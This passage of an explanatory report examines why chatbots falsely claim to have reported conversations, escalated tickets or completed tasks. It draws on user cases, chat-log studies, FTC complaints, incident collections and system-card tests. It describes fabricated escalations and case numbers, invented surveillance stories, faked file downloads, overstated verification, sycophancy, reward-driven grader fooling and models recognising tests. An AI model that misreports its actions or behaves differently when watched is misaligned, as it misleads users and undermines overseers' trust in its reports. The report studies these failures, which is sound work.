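Hourican checked the chatbot's story, as people often advise users to do, but he could check only part of it. A Google search confirmed that a named person worked at xAI, but it couldn't show whether that person had attended a meeting or whether anyone there had mentioned Hourican. He took the search result as confirmation of the whole story.

He also didn't know that a chatbot can present false information as true, according to Sözcü. Someone who doesn't know this would naturally wonder where the chatbot could have got the names if not from the company. Even people who know the industry aren't fully protected, as Adler's uncertainty about ChatGPT's abilities showed.

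Detail makes a story feel more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that could be false. "xAI discussed you at a meeting attended by these six people" can't be more probable than "xAI discussed you at a meeting", because the first can be true only if the second is. But the names give the listener something to picture, and they sound as if they were copied from a document.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much the names should have counted. It works with odds:

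odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the story is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the story is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a user first gives Ani's story a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. He finds that the names are real and thinks this is 50 times more likely if the story is true than if it is false. His new odds are 50 to 99, a probability of 50/149, or about 34%. If he then finds that the surveillance firm is real and applies the same ratio, the probability rises to about 96%.

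| Likelihood ratio for each detail | Belief at the start | After the real names | After the real firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 34% | 96% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

His arithmetic is correct, but his ratio is too high. A ratio of 50 means that an invented story would include real names at most 2% of the time. That might be reasonable for a person making up a story about a foreign company. But a language model has processed many news articles, research papers and staff profiles, so when it makes up a story about xAI, real names are the easiest ones to produce. They are about as likely to appear in a false story as in a true one, so the ratio is close to 1 and his belief should stay close to 1%.

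Hourican confirmed the names on the list with Google, so they were already public, even those of the less well-known junior employees. Ani could have found them without access to company records, either in its training text or through a web search if the app allowed one. The BBC doesn't publish the names, so it is impossible to judge how obscure they were. The evidence would have been much stronger if Ani had given him a fact that was not public at the time and that someone at xAI later confirmed independently.

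The drone is harder to dismiss, because a large drone over one house for two weeks is unusual and somewhat more likely if somebody is watching the house. But it reveals very little about who might be watching. It would have been striking if Ani had predicted the drone before Hourican saw it. It seems more likely that he saw it first and told Ani, and that the chatbot fitted his news into the story by saying the drone belonged to the surveillance company. In that case, Ani's statement added no evidence. The same goes for the phone.

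Ani's one testable prediction was that people would come at three in the morning. Suppose a user who gives the story a 34% chance of being true thinks the street would almost certainly be empty if the story is false, but would have only a 10% chance of being empty if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.1, so seeing an empty street should lower his estimate to about 5%.

Ani's next message undid much of this. If the killers stayed away because they wouldn't "risk it", he would expect an empty street even if the story were true, and the ratio returns to about 1. An explanation made up after a failed prediction shouldn't get this much credit, but a frightened person at that hour may well give it. Someone in this position can protect himself by writing down beforehand what would count against the story and showing it to another person.

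Hourican recovered slowly. Weeks later he began to read about people who had similar experiences with chatbots. He was learning how often chatbots produce convincing details for false stories, which was the number he had been missing in the formula.

### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

The calculation so far treats the names as a single mistake that a careful user could correct. Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that users who reason well are also at risk. They mathematically model a user and a chatbot discussing a claim that is either true or false. The user states an opinion, the chatbot responds with a piece of evidence, and the user updates by Bayes' rule and speaks again. A sycophantic chatbot chooses the response that supports what the user just said.

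In simulations, the chatbot's sycophancy helped cause some ideal reasoners to become almost certain of something false. Early on, the user starts to lean slightly towards the false answer, which shapes their next message. The chatbot then finds evidence to match, and the user leans further.

They also tested two remedies, preventing the chatbot from inventing facts and telling users that it may be sycophantic. The risk persisted in both cases.

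A chatbot can mislead a user with true facts alone if it leaves out the facts against a claim. Suppose there are ten true facts bearing on the claim, five for it and five against, and each fact for it doubles the odds while each fact against halves them. A user who starts at 1% and hears all ten stays at 1%, but one who hears only the five in favour multiplies his odds by 32 and reaches about 24%. (These figures are an illustration and don't come from the paper.) The real names and real firm that Ani mentioned were true facts of this kind, though it surrounded them with invention.

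The result depends on the model's assumptions. The user follows Bayes' rule exactly, which no person does, and the claim can only be true or false. The chatbot is the user's only source of evidence. Unlike Brooks, he has no brother to suspect mania, and he has no second chatbot to give a different answer. In the basic version, the user also assumes that the chatbot presents the evidence impartially, when it selects evidence to please him. The version with a warning relaxes this assumption, but the user still has to work out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot is.

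The simulations leave out friends, news and sleep, which probably makes the spiral look easier to enter than it is for most people. They also leave out grief and loneliness, so they probably make it look harder to enter than it was for Hourican, who lived alone, had just lost his cat and was hearing the story from a voice he found kind. The simulations involve no real users and don't estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that gullibility alone doesn't explain such cases.

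Hourican had no history of delusions, mania or psychosis, according to the BBC. He had recently decided to cut back on the cannabis he occasionally smoked because he wanted a clearer head.

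## What chat logs, complaints and incident collections show about how common this is

Brooks, Fisk Bennett and Hourican each took what a chatbot had told them to a researcher or a reporter. Their cases show that chatbots claim to report conversations, but not how often. To work out a rate, someone would need to count how many conversations in a large set contain a false claim of reporting. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

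The closest substitutes for a direct measure of how often chatbots make these claims are a study of chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them, a batch of complaints to a US regulator, and a collection of incidents that users posted on X.

### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the logs identify the model, it is usually GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

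The team found participants through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some of them, and some had already appeared in widely read news stories. In the paper, the team also thanks Allan Brooks for putting it in touch with participants. The study therefore overlaps with the press cases and isn't an independent check on them. The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the 19 participants don't represent chatbot users in general.

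The logs vary enormously in size. One user supplied 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and another supplied 125.

The researchers couldn't label that many messages by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. They wrote 28 codes, which are definitions with examples of what fits and what doesn't. One covers users who express suicidal thoughts, and another covers chatbots that claim to be sentient. The model read each message along with the three before it and rated how well a code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

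The team then checked 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. Gemini had matched ten of each 20 to the code, and the other ten were random. Three researchers rated each message without seeing Gemini's answer.

### The code for misrepresented abilities

The code closest to false claims of reporting covers messages in which a chatbot misrepresents what it can do. It includes claims of abilities the chatbot lacks, such as doing physical tasks or accessing private data, and claims of limits it doesn't have. It also includes overstated certainty about things nobody can verify, and practical promises the chatbot can't be expected to keep, such as a promise of privacy.

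The code excludes things the chatbot can do, such as searching the internet, and text it drafts for the user to send to someone else. It also excludes claims too vague to have any concrete meaning. The codebook's example is a chatbot's statement that it has received the user's "entire core download".

This definition would cover both ChatGPT's claim to Brooks that it had manually triggered a moderation flag and a companion character's claim to have touched the user. The codebook's example of a match is a line from a sexual role-play.

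Gemini matched the code to 83,342 chatbot messages. On average, 36.7% of the chatbot messages in a user's log matched, with each user weighted equally. All 19 users received at least five such messages. Only two other chatbot codes had more matches: praise or encouragement (134,628) and metaphysical themes such as awakening (84,430).

The paper doesn't divide the 83,342 messages by type of claim. A handful or several thousand might contain false claims of reporting, so the total doesn't show how common such claims were, even among these 19 people.

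The paper's summaries of the logs also include stories like the one Ani told Hourican. Three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them. In another log, the chatbot persuaded the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger. It is unclear from the summary who "they" were, so the claim may or may not have been about the company.

### How far the raters agreed

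Even the broad count is unreliable, because Gemini and the human raters often applied this code differently. In their limitations section, Moore and colleagues report agreement of 0.08 between Gemini and the humans, and 0.45 among the humans themselves.

These are values of kappa, a measure of how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

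Two raters who reject nearly every message will agree most of the time even if they understand the code differently, and the formula corrects for this. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. At 0.08, Gemini's labels matched the humans' barely more often than if it had flagged the same number of messages at random. A value of 0.45 is usually called moderate. It means that people who had worked with the definition still often disagreed about whether a message fitted it. (For the humans, the team used a version of kappa that handles more than two raters.)

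The paper's appendix gives different values for the same code, 0.25 and 0.384, and the paper does not explain the difference. It does give the counts behind the 0.25:

| | Most human raters said yes | Most human raters said no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini said yes | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini said no | 0 | 6 |

Gemini's labels matched the human majority's on 11 of the 20 messages (0.55). Gemini's label was "yes" for 70% of the messages and the human majority's for 25%, so chance agreement would be 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40, which gives a kappa of (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 0.25.

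If the humans had accepted two of Gemini's matches instead of five, kappa would have been about 0.09, so a difference of about three messages would explain the gap between the two published values. The team did several rounds of checking, and the lower value may be left over from an earlier one. Both values indicate poor agreement, and neither is precise because there were only 20 messages.

A majority of the human reviewers rejected nine of the 14 messages Gemini had matched. If the same share of matches were correct across all the logs, about 30,000 of the 83,342 would be correct. But with a sample of only 14, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 14,000 to 51,000.

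The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. All three raters agreed on only 12 of the 20 messages. For a message in which the chatbot told the user "I feel your feet on the Earth", two of the three said the code didn't apply, but according to the paper's own review, it probably did. Some of Gemini's apparent errors may therefore be the raters' mistakes.

The method worked much better on claims of sentience, where the humans accepted 13 of Gemini's 14 matches and kappa was 0.886. A rater can usually recognise "I feel emotions" from the words alone. But judging whether a chatbot could really have sent a report requires knowing what tools the product had, which is rarely clear from four messages of chat. This probably explains some of the disagreement.

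### Why the links don't show causes

Messages that match the ability code tend to appear in longer conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues estimated how many messages were still to come after a given message:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message matches the code, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The ratio of the expected remaining length with a match to that without one is e^b. For romantic messages, this ratio was above 2. The ability code had one of the seven largest positive estimates.

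This result mostly shows that matching messages are in long conversations. The formula accounts for how far through a conversation each message comes, so the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through a conversation of 100 messages, 50 remain, and halfway through one of 1,000, 500 remain. False claims of ability may keep people talking, but the result would look the same if long conversations led chatbots to make more false claims.

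A shared cause could also produce the link. Someone who uses a chatbot as a companion may talk to it for hours and also see it claim many times to have a body, and this code includes all of those claims. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported the conversation only after about three weeks, so those claims can't explain why it had lasted that long.

The second link concerns users who treat the chatbot as a person, for example by telling it that it deserves better. Within three messages of such a remark, the chatbot was 1.3 times as likely to misrepresent its abilities and 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience. The paper's chart labels these figures as odds ratios, which overstate the change in probability when an event is common. An odds ratio of 1.3 would raise a probability of 50% to about 57%.

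The comparison is with the average across all the logs. Conversations in which users send messages treating the chatbot as a person may contain frequent false claims both before and after those messages. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for research into causes. Running the same conversations with and without such messages would test whether the messages lead to false claims.

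### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects consumer complaints in a database that law enforcement agencies use in investigations. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints that the news site obtained through a public records request. The complaints are unverified and concern AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Many are about billing, subscriptions or cryptocurrency frauds that used xAI's name.

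Two of the complaints allege that ChatGPT claimed to have been in contact with other people or to have passed on information about the user. Neither mentions the police or a report to OpenAI's safety staff. The actual number of such complaints could be higher, because the FTC withheld some of the material and the released pages cut off long lines at the right margin.

One of the two complaints is about a man with a background in industrial control systems. In May 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that internal hiring teams had flagged his experience for jobs at major technology companies. It then gave him regular updates on his progress and invented candidate tags. In July it produced two offer letters, one with a salary of $96,500 and the other with $122,000 plus stock options. It encouraged him to show the letters to his wife as proof that the opportunity was real. This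 went on for about three months, and he says he has 50 screenshots.

In the other complaint, a user accuses ChatGPT of making threatening images and making a false claim about private conversations with business rivals. Part of the complaint's sentence about this claim is missing from the released page, so ChatGPT may have claimed that it talked to the rivals or that it showed them the user's chats.

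The clearest false claim of reporting in the release involves Grok. An inventor alleges that Grok 3 "falsely said it reported 16 crashes" to xAI. He says he lost about 15 hours, which he values at $1,824 in a claim for $21,445. If his account is right, Grok misled him in the same way as the Grokipedia user whose edits it claimed to forward for months.

In three more complaints, customers say support channels promised them help from a human that never came. A cancer patient says OpenAI's support system repeatedly claimed to have escalated his case to a specialist. A ChatGPT Pro subscriber counts more than 50 broken promises of a call or message from a supervisor. An Anthropic customer says the company's support chatbot, Fin, told them a human agent would follow up on a refund request, but nobody did.

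These complaints don't show whether the companies' software had opened tickets. In another complaint, a user says an escalation at OpenAI did lead to replies from a human specialist named Renzo, but the user found his advice misleading.

Some complainants treated a chatbot's words as inside information about its maker. One says that OpenAI's chatbot confessed that a secret psychological experiment and a monitoring team existed. Another says that three versions of ChatGPT "independently confirmed" that OpenAI had stolen their ideas. These confirmations weren't independent, because the model tends to agree with the user in every version.

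The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek allegedly promised a user compensation and a parcel delivery, along with a story about dismissed employees. The user acted on this by arranging a trip to a hotel to collect the parcel.

Two complaints out of about 200 would be 1% of complaints, not of conversations. Even that figure is unreliable, because one DeepSeek complaint appears twice in nearly identical words and several people used the same template to protest against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o.

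Chatbots also seem to have helped write some of the complaints. One includes the line "Here's a version tailored for the FTC complaint", which looks like a chatbot's introduction to a draft. A chatbot that had invented details in the conversation could have invented more when drafting the complaint.

### Incidents posted on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for AI misbehaviour in posts on X (formerly Twitter). They did the work for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

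Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) draws on 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned an AI model along with some sign of bad behaviour, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A language model screened the posts first, leaving 183,420. More detailed scoring and removing duplicates reduced these to 698 incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

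MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* puts the number of transcripts at just over 18,000. That is probably a mistake, since the paper's figure is 183,420.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the paper's definition of "scheming" covers AI systems that acted against their users' intentions, took covert or deceptive actions, or both. This could include a chatbot that pretends to forward a user's edits or a coding program that ignores an instruction. The total of 698 is therefore not a count of false claims of reporting.

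Intelligibberish calls the incidents verified, but the screening it describes checks only what a post appears to show. A screenshot can leave out an earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to play a role, and it rarely shows the tool calls. Posting habits also affect which incidents get collected. People who write software with AI may be more likely to post a strange result than people who talk to companion apps. Grok is built into X, which probably makes its replies easier to share than those of other chatbots.

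Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last. Publicity could explain some of this, because people who have read about scheming know what to look for and what to call it. To check this, the researchers also counted posts that discussed scheming. These rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that publicity alone doesn't account for the rise in incidents. But more people may also have started using AI systems that can act for them, or posting what those systems did. The researchers would need usage figures from the companies to distinguish a higher rate of misbehaviour from heavier use.

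According to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and its total had reached 1,664 by August. Without usage figures, this increase is just as hard to interpret.

The totals also depend heavily on definitions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists only 44 incidents. METR includes cases in which an AI agent, a system that can take actions through software, clearly went against its user's intention. It scores each case for overreach and deception, and 25 of the 44 involve both. The difference between 44 and 1,664 reflects what each organisation looked for and where, so neither total measures how common the behaviour is.

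### What each source could detect

| Source | Could detect | Could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | False claims of ability anywhere in a log, including ones the user never questioned | How many of the claims concerned reporting |
| FTC complaints | Claims that upset a user or cost them enough to make them complain | Claims the user still believed, and what the software did |
| Shane and colleagues | Misbehaviour that a user noticed and posted on X | Anything the user kept private or didn't notice |
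| METR | Documented cases of AI agents acting against their users | False claims by chatbots that only write text |

The chat logs are the most promising source, because they include claims that the user believed. ChatGPT's export files can also contain records of tool calls, but Moore and colleagues left out the messages that ChatGPT hides from the user, which typically include these records. A researcher with the original files could search for words such as "escalated" and "human review", read every match, and look for a corresponding tool call. Moore and colleagues have already done a similar check by hand for a rarer code, reading all 81 messages that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirming 69.

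That would give a count for 19 people in severe difficulty. To get a figure for ordinary users, a company would have to run the same search on a random sample of its conversations. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with researchers, but even with every such case, researchers could not calculate a rate without knowing the number of ordinary conversations.

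Complaints and posts on X probably miss many false claims of reporting, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to complain. Brooks wrote to OpenAI about his experience only after he had stopped believing ChatGPT.

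## What tests show about why models claim actions they did not take

In a test, researchers can choose which tools a model has, break one of them, and compare the model's reply with the log. Nobody can rerun Allan Brooks's May 2025 exchange with ChatGPT, this time with a working tool for reporting conversations, to see whether it would still have misled him.

No published experiment appears to have tested why chatbots falsely claim to have reported conversations. The nearest tests concern code a model said it had run, web searches it couldn't make, files it couldn't download and work it promised to continue later. The main suggested causes are imitation of support-desk language, missing or broken tools, training that rewards replies for looking finished, sycophancy, and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier false statements. Applying any of these to the claim "I have reported this conversation"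 is an inference. Missing or broken tools have the most experimental support as a cause, and imitation of support-desk language has the least.

### The laptop o3 didn't have

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. o3 was OpenAI's newest reasoning model, a type of model that writes a chain of thought (working text that the user mostly doesn't see) before each reply. In its tests, Transluce gave o3 no tool for running code.

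The researchers first noticed false claims while chatting with o3. They then automated the search by having another language model play the user, steer the conversation towards code and press o3 on what it had done. They used software to help sort the transcripts by type of false claim.

o3 often said it had run Python code. In the best-known exchange, it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it supplied a large number, claimed to have tested that it was prime, and blamed a copying error when the user pointed out that it wasn't. ChatGPT's answers to Brooks followed a similar course.

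The simulated user was looking for false claims, so the transcripts don't show how often o3 made them in ordinary use. Transluce's comparison between models is more informative. In it, OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't write a chain of thought.

Transluce suggested several causes. A model that usually had a code tool in training might act as if it had one when the tool is missing. Training that scores only the final answer does little to reward a model for saying that it couldn't do a step. A model that tends to agree with its user may accept the user's assumption that it ran something.

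Another suggested cause was specific to these reasoning models. The application dropped the chain of thought after each reply, so when a user asked how o3 had got a number, the model had access to the number but not the working. It then had to say that the working was missing or make something up.

Transluce couldn't retrain o3 to test these ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged the behaviour in its GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model in August 2025. It wrote that o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions, say it had completed tasks it hadn't, or fabricate prior experiences.

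### Support-desk language in the training text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. In real support chats, "I have escalated this to our team" often follows a complaint, and the person who typed it had usually just clicked a button in a ticketing system. The transcript doesn't record that click, so a model that learns from such transcripts learns when the sentence tends to appear, but nothing in the text connects it to an action.

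Invented case numbers fit this account well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argues that some errors are a statistical result of this first stage of training, even when the training text contains no mistakes. One of its examples is people's birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has rarely seen. A ticket number is similar, but when no ticket exists there is no correct number, and the model can only write something that looks like one.

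In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also lists deceptive training text as a possible source of deception. But support transcripts could lead a model to claim actions it did not take even if every sentence in them was true when written.

Imitation explains the wording of these claims better than why models make them. Models from one company presumably learn from much of the same text, yet they differ enormously in tests where tools are unavailable. Later training must therefore matter a great deal, although OpenAI also changed the mix of training text for its newest model, so comparing it with earlier models doesn't isolate the effect of later training. To test imitation directly, a company would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes support transcripts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

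### Missing and broken tools

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. In the coding test, the model might lack network access, or the task might be too large. In the browsing test, the web tool didn't work properly. In a third test, OpenAI asked questions about charts it had removed. It then counted the replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

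| Test | o3, deceptive replies | gpt-5-thinking, deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In the simplest case, o3 was asked about a missing image as if the chart were there, and it usually answered as if it could see it. A customer who writes "please open a ticket and give me the number" also implies that the chatbot can open tickets. If the wording of a request can lead a model to describe an image it doesn't have, it may also lead a model to claim it used a tool it doesn't have, though the chart test didn't involve tickets.

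Agents that can write files may create false evidence as well as make false claims. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a case in which an agent has to download a file but the download tool is unavailable. Instead of reporting the failure, a deceptive agent makes up the contents, saves them under the expected name or in the expected place on the user's machine, and reports success, so a user who checks will find a file. The paper calls this "upward" deception because the agent misleads the person it works for.

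Text-only chatbots such as the one Brooks used can't plant a file, but a support chatbot with access to a notes field could write a convincing record there without sending it to anyone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer test of the company's flagship model, released in September 2026. The model is given a task that would normally need a web search, but search is unavailable. The test measures how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the failure rate was 1.6% for Astra and 77.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

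OpenAI revised this test in late September. The two models differed by a factor of ten in the original version and by a factor of nearly fifty in the later figures. Both results show an improvement, but its size evidently depends a lot on the details of the test.

The figures of 11% for gpt-5-thinking and 77.8% for Sol also don't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because they measure different things. The first counts deceptive replies, while the second counts replies that leave something out, which could include a decent answer from memory that doesn't mention search. A model that doesn't mention a missing tool leaves the user with a wrong impression, but falsely claiming "I searched and found" is worse. A false claim of "I have escalated this" is more like the false search claim than the omission.

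For Astra's tests, OpenAI left out the standard instructions that its own products give the model to discourage this kind of deception. A developer who builds a support chatbot on the same model without similar instructions may therefore get behaviour closer to that in the tests than to ChatGPT's.

### Training that rewards a finished look

A model with a broken tool could say that the tool is broken, so the fault alone doesn't explain why the model makes a false claim instead. Kalai and colleagues offer part of an explanation in the second half of their paper, on how developers score models.

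Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing never lowers the expected score, so developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, t, and to subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

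p − 3 × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. Below that, "I don't know" scores better.

This argument concerns uncertain facts, such as a birthday, that a model might guess correctly. A false claim of reporting is a little different, because a chatbot with no ticket tool can't be right by luck when it says it has opened a ticket. Even an ordinary right-or-wrong benchmark would give the claim no points if the grader knew the truth, so training can reward it only if the grader fails to notice that it is false. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

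An example with invented numbers shows how good a grader would have to be. Suppose a person rates replies from a support chatbot that has no ticket tool. The rater gives 0.8 to "I have escalated this", which sounds helpful, and 0.5 to "I cannot do that". If the rater discovers that the first reply is false, it gets −1 instead. With a probability d of detection, the false claim earns on average

0.8 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 0.8 − 1.8d

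If d is the chance that the rater catches a false claim, making one scores better on average than the honest reply when 0.8 − 1.8d is above 0.5. This requires d to be below 0.3 ÷ 1.8, or about 17%, so training would still favour false claims if the rater caught one in seven.

| Scores (all invented) | The false claim pays while detection is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 17% |
| A detected falsehood gets −3 | 8% |
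| "I cannot do that" gets 0.7 | 6% |
| "I cannot do that" gets 0.8 | It never pays |

Raising the score for honesty by 0.2 discourages false claims slightly more here than tripling the penalty, because the penalty applies only when the rater catches the claim, which will rarely happen if the rater sees only the chat. A rater who can also see the tool log could catch nearly all false claims.

The example leaves out most of real training, in which many kinds of task shape a model's behavior at once. In the example, the model doesn't need to have any information about raters or calculate the odds, because training makes high-scoring replies more likely, whatever the reason for the score.

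OpenAI came closest to testing this cause in its work on GPT-5. It put obstacles in the model's coding tasks, broke its tools, removed content from requests, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. Deceptive replies then became less common in all three tests in the first table, and in 10 of the 11 types of coding obstacle.

This supports the reward explanation but doesn't isolate it, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The tests also resemble the training. OpenAI had trained the model on questions with the image removed, and it then did best on a test with the images removed. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that have no proper answer. There, gpt-5-thinking declined to answer in 53% of the cases where it should have, against 44% for o3. The model may have learned to report particular obstacles more than to admit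 what it can't do in general, and it is unclear whether a missing reporting tool is close enough to the trained cases for the training to carry over.

OpenAI also checked a large set of conversations representative of real use. A separate monitoring program scanned each chain of thought for signs of deception and flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a validation set, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The flags cover several kinds of deception, some minor, so neither percentage measures the rate of false claims about actions. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model when Brooks was using it, has no chain of thought for such a program to scan.

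### Finished work and promised work

False claims about completed tasks continued in the 2026 models. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated how the model would behave in ChatGPT. It took past conversations, removed the last reply, had Sol write a new one, and counted the problems. It forecast that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

The forecast is fairly uncertain. OpenAI used a loose statistical threshold that would make one comparison in ten look significant even if nothing had changed, and it didn't correct for checking several categories. When it compared simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with real ones, the typical simulated rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, but not necessarily all of it.

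Another test in the same system card is closer to what ChatGPT told Brooks. It checks whether a model promises to keep working, monitor something or come back later when the software gives it no way to do so. "I will escalate this for review" is the same kind of promise when the chatbot has no way to escalate anything.

Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5. Only two to five cases remained at each setting, too few for firm conclusions. In these cases, Sol's chain of thought often included a plan to avoid promising later work, but the final answer subtly promised it anyway. A habit of phrasing left over from training would explain this better than a plan to deceive.

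In a more worrying example from OpenAI's internal use of Sol, the company's monitor reported that the model had edited a research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't. After someone challenged it, Sol looked at the script and found that it inserted the known answer instead of computing it.

A model may also take credit for work that already existed. In tests on its own coding conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. No tool was missing in these cases. One possible reason is a reward for looking finished. Another is that a model has no memory of typing the code, so it has to work out who did what from the text in front of it, and it can get that wrong.

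OpenAI tested Astra on coding tasks for false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification and ongoing background work. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI released later in September. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, so these ratios are better evidence of how the models compare than of how often users will encounter false claims in ordinary use.

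Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves worse in real use. It found such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples from Astra, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed, and warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are therefore weak evidence. A model that has encountered many tests may well take an obviously broken search tool as a sign of another.

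### Sycophancy

The evidence for sycophancy as a cause comes mainly from the incidents themselves. Chatbots tend to tell users who want a report that one exists, and the Facebook agent that invented a case number retracted it once the customer accused it of making the number up. An experiment to test this explanation would keep the tools fixed and change only how badly the user wants a report. None of the tests in OpenAI's system cards does this.

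*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on sycophancy in long chats, though it didn't measure false claims of ability. It covers 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which another model, Kimi K2, played a user with a conspiracy theory, a delusion or a pseudo-scientific idea. Two research assistants graded each reply for eight behaviours, including sycophancy, pushback and reinforcement of delusions.

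In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and was more often sycophantic than critical. If sycophancy does lead chatbots to invent reports, that cause was weaker in GPT-5 but still present.

One of their GPT-4o conversations resembles the inside-knowledge stories. The simulated user was worried about vaccines, and the chatbot offered to draft a "fictional" whistleblower memo about tampering. It then said the memo "looks and reads like a real internal leak" and offered to write a fake company denial. Unlike Ani, which claimed to have seen xAI's meeting logs, GPT-4o didn't claim to have seen any real documents, but it wrote the memo for a user who was already inclined to believe such a leak existed.

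The study also compared the chat interface with the API, which developers and most researchers use to access a model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 showed more in the chat interface, though the difference was smaller. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in August 2025, and the reverse in October.

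A test of false reporting claims would therefore need to be run more than once, in the product people use. Kirgis and colleagues used 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and their graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios could easily shift in a larger study.

Luke Nicholls's simulated conversations at City University of New York suggest that role-play is another cause. Grok was prone to affirming delusions in these tests, and it took up role-play more readily than the other models. Role-play may help explain Ani's claims, but it fits those of Facebook's support chatbot poorly, since nobody had asked that chatbot to play a character.

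Sycophancy alone also doesn't explain the denials. When Brooks doubted the report, ChatGPT insisted that it was real, whereas a chatbot that merely agreed with its user would have shared his doubt. o3 likewise defended its claims about an imaginary computer when users questioned them. Both models stuck to what they had already written, despite the user's apparent view.

### Earlier false claims in a long conversation

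Once a chatbot has written "I have escalated this", any later answer about the report continues a text that says the report exists. If the user asks about its status, "It is now with the review team" fits that text, while "There is no report" contradicts what the chatbot said earlier. Probably few conversations in its training text contain such a reversal.

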